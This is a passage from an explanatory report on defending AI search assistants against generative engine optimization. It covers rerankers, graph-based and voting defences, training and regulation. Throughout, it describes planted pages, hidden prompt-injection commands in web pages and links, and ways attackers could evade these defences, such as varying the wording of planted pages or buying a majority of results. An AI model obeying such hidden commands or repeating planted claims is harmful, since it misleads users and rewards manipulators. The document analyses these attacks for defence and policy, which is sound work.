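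Some rewritten pages still reach the context, so the second part gives the answering model a written set of rules, which starts out empty. The model answers training questions, and a second model compares the good answers with those that cited the rewritten page or ignored too many untouched ones. The second model then adds, refines, merges or removes rules. Each rule lists warning signs and signs that a page is fine after all, and specifies whether to use the page normally, keep it as a backup, or leave it out. After four rounds the rules stay fixed and go into every prompt. Both parts together needed only 36 training cases, built from 12 questions and three rewriting methods.

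### What GEO Defender's results measure

Li and colleagues tested the defence on 88 other questions. Each question had ten web pages, one of which they rewrote with each of seven methods, giving 616 cases. The defence reduced the average attack success rate across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 50.32% to 6.20%, and the rate with the defence was below 8% for every model.

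The defended answers also contained, on average, 94.12% as many citations to untouched pages as answers to the same questions when no page was rewritten. For undefended answers the figure was 87.80%, because some citations went to the rewritten page instead. With the defence, results ranged from 86.68% for GPT-5.5 to 105.25% for Claude, which cited untouched pages more often than it had before any rewriting.

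For GPT-5.5, the researchers also tested each part alone.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign evidence use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Reranking part only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written guidance only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The reranker accounts for most of the reduction in attacks and loses little benign evidence. Adding the guidance halves the remaining attacks but also loses about 12 points of benign evidence, so an operator might reasonably use the reranker alone. The paper doesn't test the reranker without the order penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

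Answer quality hardly changed on average. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated about a quarter of the defended answers better than the answers without any rewritten page and about a quarter worse. Only GPT-5.5's own answers showed a statistically significant decline.

No attacker in these tests knew about the defence, and all seven rewriting methods were designed for undefended engines. Four of the methods were new to the defence. It worked about as well against two of these as against the familiar ones, but its results varied more against the other two. An optimizer like CORE would get its feedback from the defended engine and might learn which rewrites escape demotion. The code is public, so an attacker could also test rewrites on their own copy of the defence.

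Each test list contained exactly one rewritten page. If about a tenth of web pages are optimized, as Chu and colleagues' estimate suggests, and those pages are spread at random, roughly a quarter of ten-page lists would contain two or more of them.

A larger problem is that the paper counts any citation of the rewritten page as an "attack success", even if the citation supports a true statement. The paper doesn't report how often the models cited the same page before the rewrite, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Undefended answers had 12.2% fewer citations of untouched pages than answers based on the original lists. If the rewritten page's 0.503 citations per answer exactly made up for that drop, an answer cited about 4.1 pages in total (0.503/0.122). The models would then have cited an average page among the ten candidates 41% of the time.

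Rewriting would therefore have added about 9 percentage points, and GEO Defender would have removed 44. This fits the frozen reranker's results, which had 345 of the 616 rewritten pages (56%) in the top five, compared with the 50% expected from a random order. The estimate assumes that the chosen pages were average candidates before they were rewritten, but GEO Defender still seems to do much more than cancel the advantage of rewriting.

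The reranker may also penalize AI editing in general. All the rewritten pages came from optimizers that use language models, and Li and colleagues, unlike Chu and colleagues, did not include copies that a model had only polished. It could therefore have learned to recognize AI prose, as some detectors do.

### Letting pages check one another

Other defences ignore style and look for agreement between pages. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the observation that a planted page usually copies the question's wording so that the search finds it, but otherwise has little in common with honest pages on the subject. GRADA fetches ten pages, links those that resemble each other, and keeps the five best-connected ones. The strength of a link is

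weight = max(0, similarity of the two pages − 0.4 × sum of their similarities to the query)

Suppose two honest pages about cuff sizes have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 each to the query. The link between them has a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. A planted page that repeats the question has a similarity of 0.9 to the query but only 0.5 to each honest page. Its link to either one would have a weight of 0.5 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.5) = −0.06, and because this is negative, the planted page gets no link. Scores then spread along the links as in PageRank, again with d = 0.85. A page without links keeps only 15% of an average page's score.

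*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method designed to prevent one page from affecting how the model reads the others. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each page, or from small groups of pages, and then combines the answers. A planted page, whether it contains a lie or a hidden command, can corrupt only the answer drawn from that page or its group.

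For multiple-choice questions, the answer given by the most pages wins. Suppose a user asks whether a blood pressure cuff should be level with the heart, and the search returns ten pages. An attacker gets two pages into the list, pushing out the two lowest-ranked ones. Of the eight that remain, five give "yes", two give "no" and one gives no answer. Even if both planted pages give "no", "yes" wins by 5 to 4. With a third planted page, which pushes out another "yes", "no" wins by 5 to 4. The attacker can't change the outcome if the leading answer's margin among the remaining pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

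This rule's guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Using Mistral-7B, a small open model, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions when one of the ten pages was planted.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as votes for the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. This loses information, and the guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions with short answers. Another version combines the model's predictions for the next word. Depending on the task and version, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended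 system.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues compared GRADA with the keyword version of RobustRAG on three sets of questions, using GPT-3.5 and one planted page with a false answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | With GRADA | With RobustRAG | Accuracy without an attack, no defence | With GRADA | With RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 48.0 |
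| MS MARCO | 46.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 59.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 68.3 |

GRADA doesn't reduce accuracy on the first two sets and adds only about 0.05 seconds per question. It lowers accuracy by 14 points on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires facts from two pages on different subjects. Such pages don't resemble each other, so GRADA may discard one of them.

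*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the loss of information in RobustRAG. Like RobustRAG, it gets a separate answer from each page, but it then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages without a contradiction, preferring higher-ranked pages in a tie, and gives the whole set to the answering model. For example, if pages 1, 2 and 3 agree and pages 1, 2 and 5 also agree, it keeps pages 1, 2 and 3.

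ReliabilityRAG works much better than RobustRAG for long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies, a command hidden in the last of ten pages cut an undefended system's quality score from 81 to 10 out of 100. ReliabilityRAG scored 80 without the attack and 79 with it, while RobustRAG scored 61 in both cases. When the attack was on the top-ranked page, ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of questions about current events correctly, RobustRAG 68% and the undefended system 49%.

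### When agreement misleads

All three methods need honest pages to outnumber planted ones. RobustRAG's guarantee falls to zero when five of ten pages are malicious. Shen and colleagues prove that ReliabilityRAG is likely to exclude planted pages if they make up at most a fifth of a large set and the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. It still worked fairly well in a test where 40% of 50 pages were corrupted, but those were the lowest-ranked pages, which the method treats as least reliable. The researchers argue that attackers will struggle to rank highly because search engines have fought spam for decades. Chen and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt this, since simple changes such as shorter paragraphs doubled some test pages' share of retrievals.

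Even fewer planted pages may be enough to defeat GRADA. For example, two planted pages that copy the question might have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.9 to the query. The link between them then has a weight of 0.95 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.23. If they have no links to other pages, they pass their scores back and forth, and the formula gives each of them the same score as an average page. Zheng, Gema and colleagues suggest merging near-identical planted pages beforehand, and they ran their main tests with only one planted page. An attacker could vary the wording enough to keep the pages from being merged.

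Buying a majority of the retrieved pages can be cheap on an obscure topic. If the 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14 fill the list, they resemble each other, win a majority vote and form the largest set without contradictions. Checking for agreement then makes the false answer look better supported.

The opposite case is a true claim that appears on only one page, which a system that only counts agreement can't distinguish from a false claim on a single page. Suppose the maker publishes a new accuracy test that nobody else has reported yet. With its default settings and ten usable answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it occurs in at least two of them, so it drops the result. ReliabilityRAG keeps the result unless it contradicts the older pages, which a surprising result may well do.

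Voting also works less well on questions where honest pages disagree. Ten reviews may recommend ten different monitors, leaving no majority. None of the three methods is likely to stop a truthful rewrite, because it still agrees with other pages on the facts. The tests of these methods used planted answers and hidden commands instead.

### Warnings, labels and refusals

The simplest measure at the writing stage is to tell the model to be careful. Li and colleagues tested a general warning to prefer claims that other results support and not to cite a page just because it is polished. Average attack success fell only from 50.32% to 46.98%. The warning had the largest effect on GPT-5.5, where attack success fell from 45.45% to 36.36%, but the model's use of untouched pages also fell by 18 points. GEO Defender's written rules worked far better on the same model, with the reranker unchanged. Specific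 examples of what to distrust seem to help more than a general warning, at least when the attack resembles the examples.

Asking a model to rate the credibility of its documents helped little in a quick side experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026). The model first judged how trustworthy the documents were and then rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The experiment used only one open model, gpt-oss-20b, and ordinary documents rather than planted ones.

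Source labels have a clearer effect, although Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh them. The labels also have to be correct, so the operator should take them from the web address rather than from the page's own description of its source.

Models don't reliably cross-check pages, even when honest ones are available. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues gave the models one false page along with four untouched ones, and the attack still succeeded 55.7% of the time. A separate step that compares claims across pages would avoid relying on the model to cross-check, but it would have the same problems as voting.

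A model could also decline to choose between conflicting sources. Schuster and colleagues repeated their conflict test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. This was the sensible answer when two unlabelled tables disagreed about an invented person, since nothing favoured either table. Most of the models rarely chose it. Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59.4%, but OLMo-2 32B gave it only 0.2%. Adding source labels made little difference for most models.

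When products compete, abstaining can give a manipulator part of what it wants. If a false recall notice leads the assistant to say that it can't judge a rival's monitor, the rival loses the recommendation. For a factual dispute, it would be better to report both claims with their sources. Hidden commands instead call for separating instructions from data, because the model should never treat a hidden command as evidence.

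### Training models to weigh evidence

Developers could instead try to remove the preferences that manipulators exploit. Work on style has concentrated on reward models, which grade what the assistant writes. Fein and colleagues found that correcting these models for length can overshoot. Even a perfect correction might not help much, because an assistant that has learned to write plainly may still rely on a showy page. The experiments tested only how reward models grade answers, so they don't show whether the finished assistant resists a manipulated web page.

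A model's source preferences can change with its training data. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, balanced data kept small models from learning to favour an invented shop. Such data would help an honest newcomer, but it would also make a fraudster's unknown site more persuasive.

Schuster and colleagues tried to keep that caution while making repetition less effective. Their additional training reduced the models' bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences, including for kinds of sources that the training didn't cover. This comes closest to a defence against deliberate manipulation, since a manipulator would repeat claims. However, the repeated claims came from the researchers' own conflict tests, not from an attacker trying to get around the new training.

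Two 2026 papers train search agents (models that run their own searches) to handle evidence better. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* rewards an agent for recognizing whether its sources are independent and for dealing properly with conflicts between them. With the search results held fixed, this training raised an independent judge's average grade from 2.83 to 4.19. A vote between pages can't recognize that 13 posts share one origin, which is the kind of judgment this training rewards. However, the grade measures how well answers handle evidence, not how often an attack succeeds.

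*SOAR* (2026) rewards agents whose reasoning steps match the sources they name. That makes an answer easier to audit, but an agent can correctly attribute a false claim to its source and still treat the claim as true.

### What an honest small publisher stands to lose

GEO Defender learns to rank truthful rewrites below the originals. C-GEO Guard, the detector that Zheng and colleagues trained on distorted claims, instead learns to separate truthful rewrites from false ones, and it blocks the truthful ones no more often than untouched text. If the maker's page has three passages and the errors are independent, C-GEO Guard has a 6% to 7% chance of wrongly blocking at least one, whether or not the maker has optimized the page.

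GEO Defender sharply reduces citations to a rewritten page, even when the rewrite is truthful. Suppose the maker's page is among the ten candidates for 100 questions. By the estimate above, without a defence the original page would get about 41 citations and a truthful rewrite about 50. With GEO Defender, the rewrite would get only about 6. If the maker leaves its page alone and a rival rewrites, the maker's page would get about 40 citations without the defence and 43 with it. GEO Defender therefore helps publishers who can't afford to optimize their pages.

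| Situation | C-GEO Guard | GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The maker rewrites its page truthfully | Treats it like an untouched page | Removes most of its citations |
| A rival rewrites truthfully and the maker doesn't | Leaves the rival's advantage in place | Gives the maker slightly more citations |
| A rival adds a false claim backed by fake studies | Roughly halves the attack success rate | Probably demotes the page if it looks optimized; not tested |
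| A rival changes one number on a plain page | Probably lets it through | Probably lets it through |

The maker can't easily follow the advice to leave its page alone, because it has to update the page occasionally. Moving a test result to the top or having ChatGPT tidy the text may resemble the rewrites that GEO Defender learned to demote. A large company could test versions until it found one that the reranker didn't demote, but a small one might lose its citations without knowing why, since demoted pages aren't flagged and the company would have no flag to appeal.

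Li and colleagues call these rewrites attacks and argue, citing Martinez, that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism. A reranker can't detect intent. Martinez's own test is whether a rewrite is truthful, preserves the original meaning, is disclosed and contains no hidden instructions. By that standard, a truthful and openly published rewrite isn't manipulation just because its author wants to be cited.

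Some of the demoted pages may have deserved a lower rank, though, because rewriting may have introduced false claims. Li and colleagues describe the rewrites as factually consistent with the originals but report no check of this. One of their seven methods comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, whose strategies include adding statistics. Kong and colleagues found in a test that this strategy can lead a model to make up numbers.

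A milder reranker could be trained to give the original and the truthful rewrite the same score. Training would penalize any difference between the two scores, as Chu and colleagues did for polished copies, instead of rewarding the reranker for demoting the rewrite. Rewriting would then neither help nor hurt the maker. Li and colleagues didn't test this option.

An operator can test its own defence by running four versions of pages from small publishers through the system: the original, an AI-polished copy, a truthful optimized rewrite and a false optimized rewrite. If the polished copy gets fewer citations than the original, the defence is penalizing AI editing. If the truthful rewrite gets far fewer than the original, the defence is penalizing optimization, not just cancelling its effect.

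## Deciding what publishers may do, and enforcing it

Neither a reranker nor a regulator can tell from a page why the monitor maker moved its accuracy result to the top. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the governance of GEO, that honest and malicious publishers have the same objective, to be more visible in the answer. They differ in the limits they accept. A malicious publisher makes up a citation where an honest one adds a real one, but the two pages can look alike.

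### Possible criteria

Many of Google's spam rules depend on intent, for example on whether a publisher created pages "primarily" to manipulate rankings. This criterion works when an edit has no other plausible purpose, such as adding white text on a white background, which doesn't help shoppers. It works badly for visible text, because anyone who optimizes a page wants to be cited, and a publisher can always claim that it wrote a paragraph for its customers.

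Truthfulness is easier to check. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that the only question is whether a text contains false information, including false praise. But a maker can mislead people with true statements, for instance by running three accuracy tests and having 20 sites repeat the best result. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law researchers at Nankai University, discuss such campaigns and argue that neither frequent repetition nor an AI recommendation is enough to establish a violation. An authority would have to judge whether the campaign as a whole misleads people.

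The effect on the user matters most, but it is a poor standard for publishers because they can't predict it. A truthful rewrite of a product page might push a better monitor out of ChatGPT's answers in May and have no effect in June, after a model update. Under that standard, the same page would be manipulation one month and acceptable the next. The company that runs the assistant is better able to measure and correct such effects.

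Martinez proposes four tests that limit what a publisher may do in pursuit of visibility. A page has to pass all of them:

1. **Meaning.** The facts and their qualifications remain true.
2. **Evidence.** Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
3. **No commands.** The page informs the user and doesn't give the model hidden instructions.
4. **Disclosure and fairness.** The publisher reveals its commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

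Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes a similar list for Chinese law: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A proportionality test, which Martinez does not include, might help with the 20 sites, where each copy is true but there are too many copies.

### Hard cases

The table applies Martinez's tests to five things the monitor maker might do.

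| Practice | Meaning | Evidence | No commands | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a true accuracy figure to its page | Passes if the qualifications stay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Open a paragraph with the buyer's likely question | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rank its own monitor first without testing any | Doubtful | Fails | Passes | Passes if the page shows who published it |
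| Pay for an honest review that looks independent | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Buy reviews from people who never used the monitor | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A true figure can still mislead. If the monitor was accurate to within 3 mmHg only in adults under 60, a page that omits the age limit implies that the monitor is this accurate for all ages.

A publisher can echo users' words in one paragraph that answers a likely question without violating Google's policy on mass-produced content. However, Google's guide for website owners warns against creating separate content for every variation of a query, and doing so mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers violates the policy.

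The most disputed case is a maker ranking its own product first. Search Engine Land calls this a grey area when the publisher has no independent testing, clear method or outside validation. A maker that published its method and full results could pass all four tests. Readers on the maker's own site can also see who did the ranking, but an assistant may repeat the ranking without mentioning that the maker wrote it. The user then doesn't see the disclosure that made the page acceptable.

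The tests often require information that isn't on the page, such as laboratory records or proof of payment, so a detector that reads only the text can't enforce them.

### What the platforms forbid

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in Search. According to PPC Land (2026), this extended existing rules and added no new ones. The policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies' ban on hidden text clearly covers the fictional camera page on which Nestaas and colleagues hid a command in tiny white letters.

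Google's rules on paid coverage mostly concern links. A company may not pay for an article, or send someone a free product, in return for a link that improves its ranking. The link is acceptable if the publisher marks it as sponsored in the page's code to tell Google not to count it. This protects a ranking method that counts links, such as PageRank, but a language model reads the words around the link. A paid review with a correctly marked link can still put praise the maker paid for into the model's context.

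The general ban on manipulating AI answers may cover such reviews. Search Engine Journal (2026) interprets the ban as including buying citations, but Google doesn't list that as an example. Google's policies also don't mention companies that rank themselves first. In April 2026 a Google spokesperson said the company knew about low-quality lists and was working to combat them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026).

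Google now enforces its rule against renting another site's reputation differently in Europe. It made the change after discussions with the European Commission, according to *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Elsewhere, a rented review section may receive a manual penalty after human review. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead separate the section from the main site and let it rank on its own merits. Publishers there can appeal, and eligible ones can take a dispute to mediation. Google still worries that a broad reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act could stop it from acting against real threats to its results.

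In its guidelines for site owners, Microsoft threatens to demote or remove pages that attempt prompt injection against Bing's language models. Wen, Zhang and colleagues also cite a February 2026 Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden prompts to make assistants recommend particular companies. OpenAI and Perplexity have acknowledged the field tests with planted posts, but only in general terms, without specifying which edits publishers may make.

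The Chinese company DeepSeek announced on October 17, 2026, that its new search service for developers filters out GEO manipulation. In a commentary on the announcement, *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, 寻空 (2026) cautions that announcing a filter doesn't mean the filter can recognize all manipulation.

### Has enforcement changed the answers?

Google released a spam update on June 24, 2026 and finished rolling it out two days later. Google described it only as "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). The update came a month after the clarification on AI answers, but the timing doesn't show that it targeted them.

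The most detailed data come from Lily Ray, the search consultant who gave Germain the idea for his hot-dog article. For Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray collected AI Overviews for 100 queries such as "best help desk software" on three dates between April 15 and June 8, 2026. The overviews contained 323 citations of lists in which a company promoted itself. In 224 of these (69%), the overview didn't recommend that company. It often recommended better-known rivals from the same list, so a small company that publishes such a list may be promoting its competitors.

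Ray believes that Google has separated the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. The 69% figure is weak evidence of a change, because it combines all three dates and Ray gives no earlier rate for comparison. Ray also doesn't compare it with chance. If a market has 20 vendors and an overview recommends five, a vendor picked at random would be left out 75% of the time. A list could therefore help its publisher slightly and still produce Ray's result. Monaco and colleagues found that answer engines mention popular brands more often anyway, which could explain why the overviews recommended well-known rivals.

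Ray also examined more than 40 sites whose Google traffic began to fall around January 20, 2026. Many had published hundreds of lists in which they ranked themselves first. The drop looks more like enforcement, but most of the sites had also mass-produced other pages for search engines, so the lists may not have caused it. Ray expected the losses to spread to ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land, but they may not spread far, since ChatGPT retrieved few of Google's top results in Chen and Koudas's test.

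The marketing agency Seer Interactive, in *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, analyzed more than 2 million citations and reported a 30% monthly decline for such lists. A model update could have caused this as easily as a penalty. A better test would track recommendations before and after a penalty, for both the penalized brands and similar brands that Google did not penalize.

### Fake reviews and hidden advertising

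In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024. A business may not write or buy reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or pass off a review site it controls as independent. The monitor maker would break this rule by ranking itself first on a site that poses as an independent reviewer, but not by publishing the same list on its own site under its own name. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation.

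The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025, along with paid reviews where the payment is concealed. Businesses that publish reviews, or information derived from them, must take reasonable steps against fakes. An AI summary of customer reviews seems to count as derived information, so this duty might extend to answer engines. The UK regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

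These bans cover reviews by made-up customers, but not every made-up fact. For example, they don't cover an article about an invented clinical trial, because it isn't a customer review. General laws against misleading advertising can apply to the article, but the authorities first have to find out who was behind it.

Disclosure rules have a different gap. Wen, Zhang and colleagues note that US rules require clear labels on paid advertisements so that readers can recognize them. Suppose the maker pays a health blogger, who writes "sponsored" at the top of a favourable review. ChatGPT then cites the review and tells a user that reviewers praise the monitor's accuracy, but the user sees no label. OpenAI received no money from the maker, so it isn't clear that a duty to label paid advertising applies to it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues want policymakers to make clear that undisclosed commercial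 influence in an AI answer can count as deceptive marketing.

### China's response

On April 30, 2026, roughly six weeks after the television broadcast about the fictional wristband, China's internet regulator announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, including data poisoning, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). The authorities removed or penalized more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). These totals also cover violent material, impersonation and content that endangers minors, so they don't show how much GEO manipulation the campaign stopped.

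Chinese regulators have fined two GEO providers for making up information. IT之家 reports in *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) that a provider in Shenzhen probed AI models to learn what they cite, then made up industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The city's market regulator fined it 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for false advertising. In June, a Beijing district had fined another provider the same amount for inventing figures about itself, including a 49% market share.

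Such fines may not deter a successful provider. Liu and colleagues found entry prices of up to $2,500 a month. At that price, three months' income from one client would cover the fine. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued after the broadcast and that providers had started using milder terms such as "source management".

What the authorities must prove depends on the legal basis for the case. According to Chen and Zhu, they can prove false advertising without showing that an AI system repeated the claim or that a customer believed it, so they don't have to trace an advertisement into an answer. To prove that a provider disrupted an AI service, they would need evidence of technical interference beyond a wrong answer. The Beijing regulator nevertheless concluded that the false figures had interfered with AI search products.

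Chen and Zhu would divide responsibility according to what each party knew and controlled. A client that ordered false ratings would normally bear most of it, and a provider that knowingly helped could also be liable. The AI company would not automatically be liable for what it cites or exempt from liability. Authorities would also have to check that the false claim had stopped spreading, since copies can outlast the original article.

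The industry has written its own rules. More than 40 Chinese organizations launched an initiative for responsible GEO in April, and *影响AI答案的红线在哪* (范, 2026) describes a follow-up guide that sorts nine kinds of risk into three groups. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that China also has voluntary standards on visibility metrics, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation. Honest companies can use these documents to choose a provider, but a provider that invents ratings has little reason to follow them.

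### Labels on answers

Wen, Zhang and colleagues propose that assistants label an answer when its sources have a commercial connection. To avoid false alarms, the label would appear only when pages that the model read or cited for important claims contain clear signals, such as affiliate links or links marked as sponsored. The label would explain that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong.

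This design labels only publishers who disclose their interests. A blogger who leaves the link to the maker unmarked avoids the label and looks independent, so if the label reduces trust, publishers have a reason to hide their interests. Wen, Zhang and colleagues warn of this incentive themselves and suggest that platforms demote sources caught hiding a commercial interest. Platforms would need evidence from outside the page to catch them.

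The label could also become too common to be useful. Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate links on 29% of the results that Startpage returned for product-review queries. If an assistant cited six of these results in each answer, chosen independently, 87% of its answers would cite at least one page with an affiliate link (1 − 0.71⁶). Labelling individual claims instead of the whole answer would tell the user more.

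### Explanations and audits

Wen, Zhang and colleagues also worry that if millions of people rely on one assistant, a small change in what it retrieves can shift attention from one product to another for all of them. As evidence, they put 30 questions and a paraphrase of each to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. GPT-5.4 cited different domains for 83% of the pairs, and the three Gemini models did so for every pair. They didn't compare this with asking the same question twice. Schulte and colleagues found low overlap even when the same question was repeated, so ordinary variation may account for much of the result.

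The proposed remedy is to let people see and challenge the selection. An assistant could have a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence. Regulators would require companies to describe in general terms which sources are eligible and how the system filters them. Spammers would read these descriptions too, but Wen, Zhang and colleagues reply that companies can leave out sensitive details. However, a description too vague to help spammers may also not help a monitor maker whose page has disappeared. In individual appeals, like those Google offers in Europe, the company gives the affected publisher its reasons without publishing the whole method.

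Outside audits don't require the company to reveal anything. An auditor would send a fixed set of questions to several assistants every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record the answers and citations. Wen, Zhang and colleagues put the cost at roughly $50 to $300, but their calculation covers only the search fees for 10,000 to 30,000 queries. With GPT-5.4 writing the answers, the same number of queries would cost $325 to $975.

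Asking 160 questions eight times a day for two weeks would still cost only about $580 at the GPT-5.4 rate. Establishing who paid for a suspicious article and whether its claims are true costs more. API audits can also miss what ordinary users see, since API searches don't return most of the pages that the ChatGPT website cites.

### The advantage to established brands

Platforms could also reward sources with a good record, as Wen, Zhang and colleagues suggest. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek already does something similar. It puts government sites, official brand sites, reports by authoritative institutions and central state media in the top tier, followed by licensed local and trade media. It treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk. Some Chinese journalists and academics want the government to go further and issue a list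 of approved sources.

Tiers make manipulation more expensive without ruling it out. One GEO provider told Beijing Youth Daily that it places paid articles on news sites because models give regular media more weight. A large company can afford this more easily than a new one. The newspaper also reports that many GEO clients are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on major platforms. A strict list of approved sources would therefore hurt honest newcomers as well as fraudsters.

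Martinez suggests certifying the rewriting process instead. A certifier would confirm that a rewrite keeps the facts and sources, contains no commands to the model and remains readable. A company wouldn't need an established reputation to get a certificate, and having one wouldn't guarantee a higher rank. But someone would have to pay for the checks, and a fee that is trivial for a large manufacturer could exceed what a small one earns from AI recommendations. Martinez also wants platforms to publish regular figures on how concentrated their sources are. Separate figures for small publishers could show whether a new rule was pushing them out of the answers.
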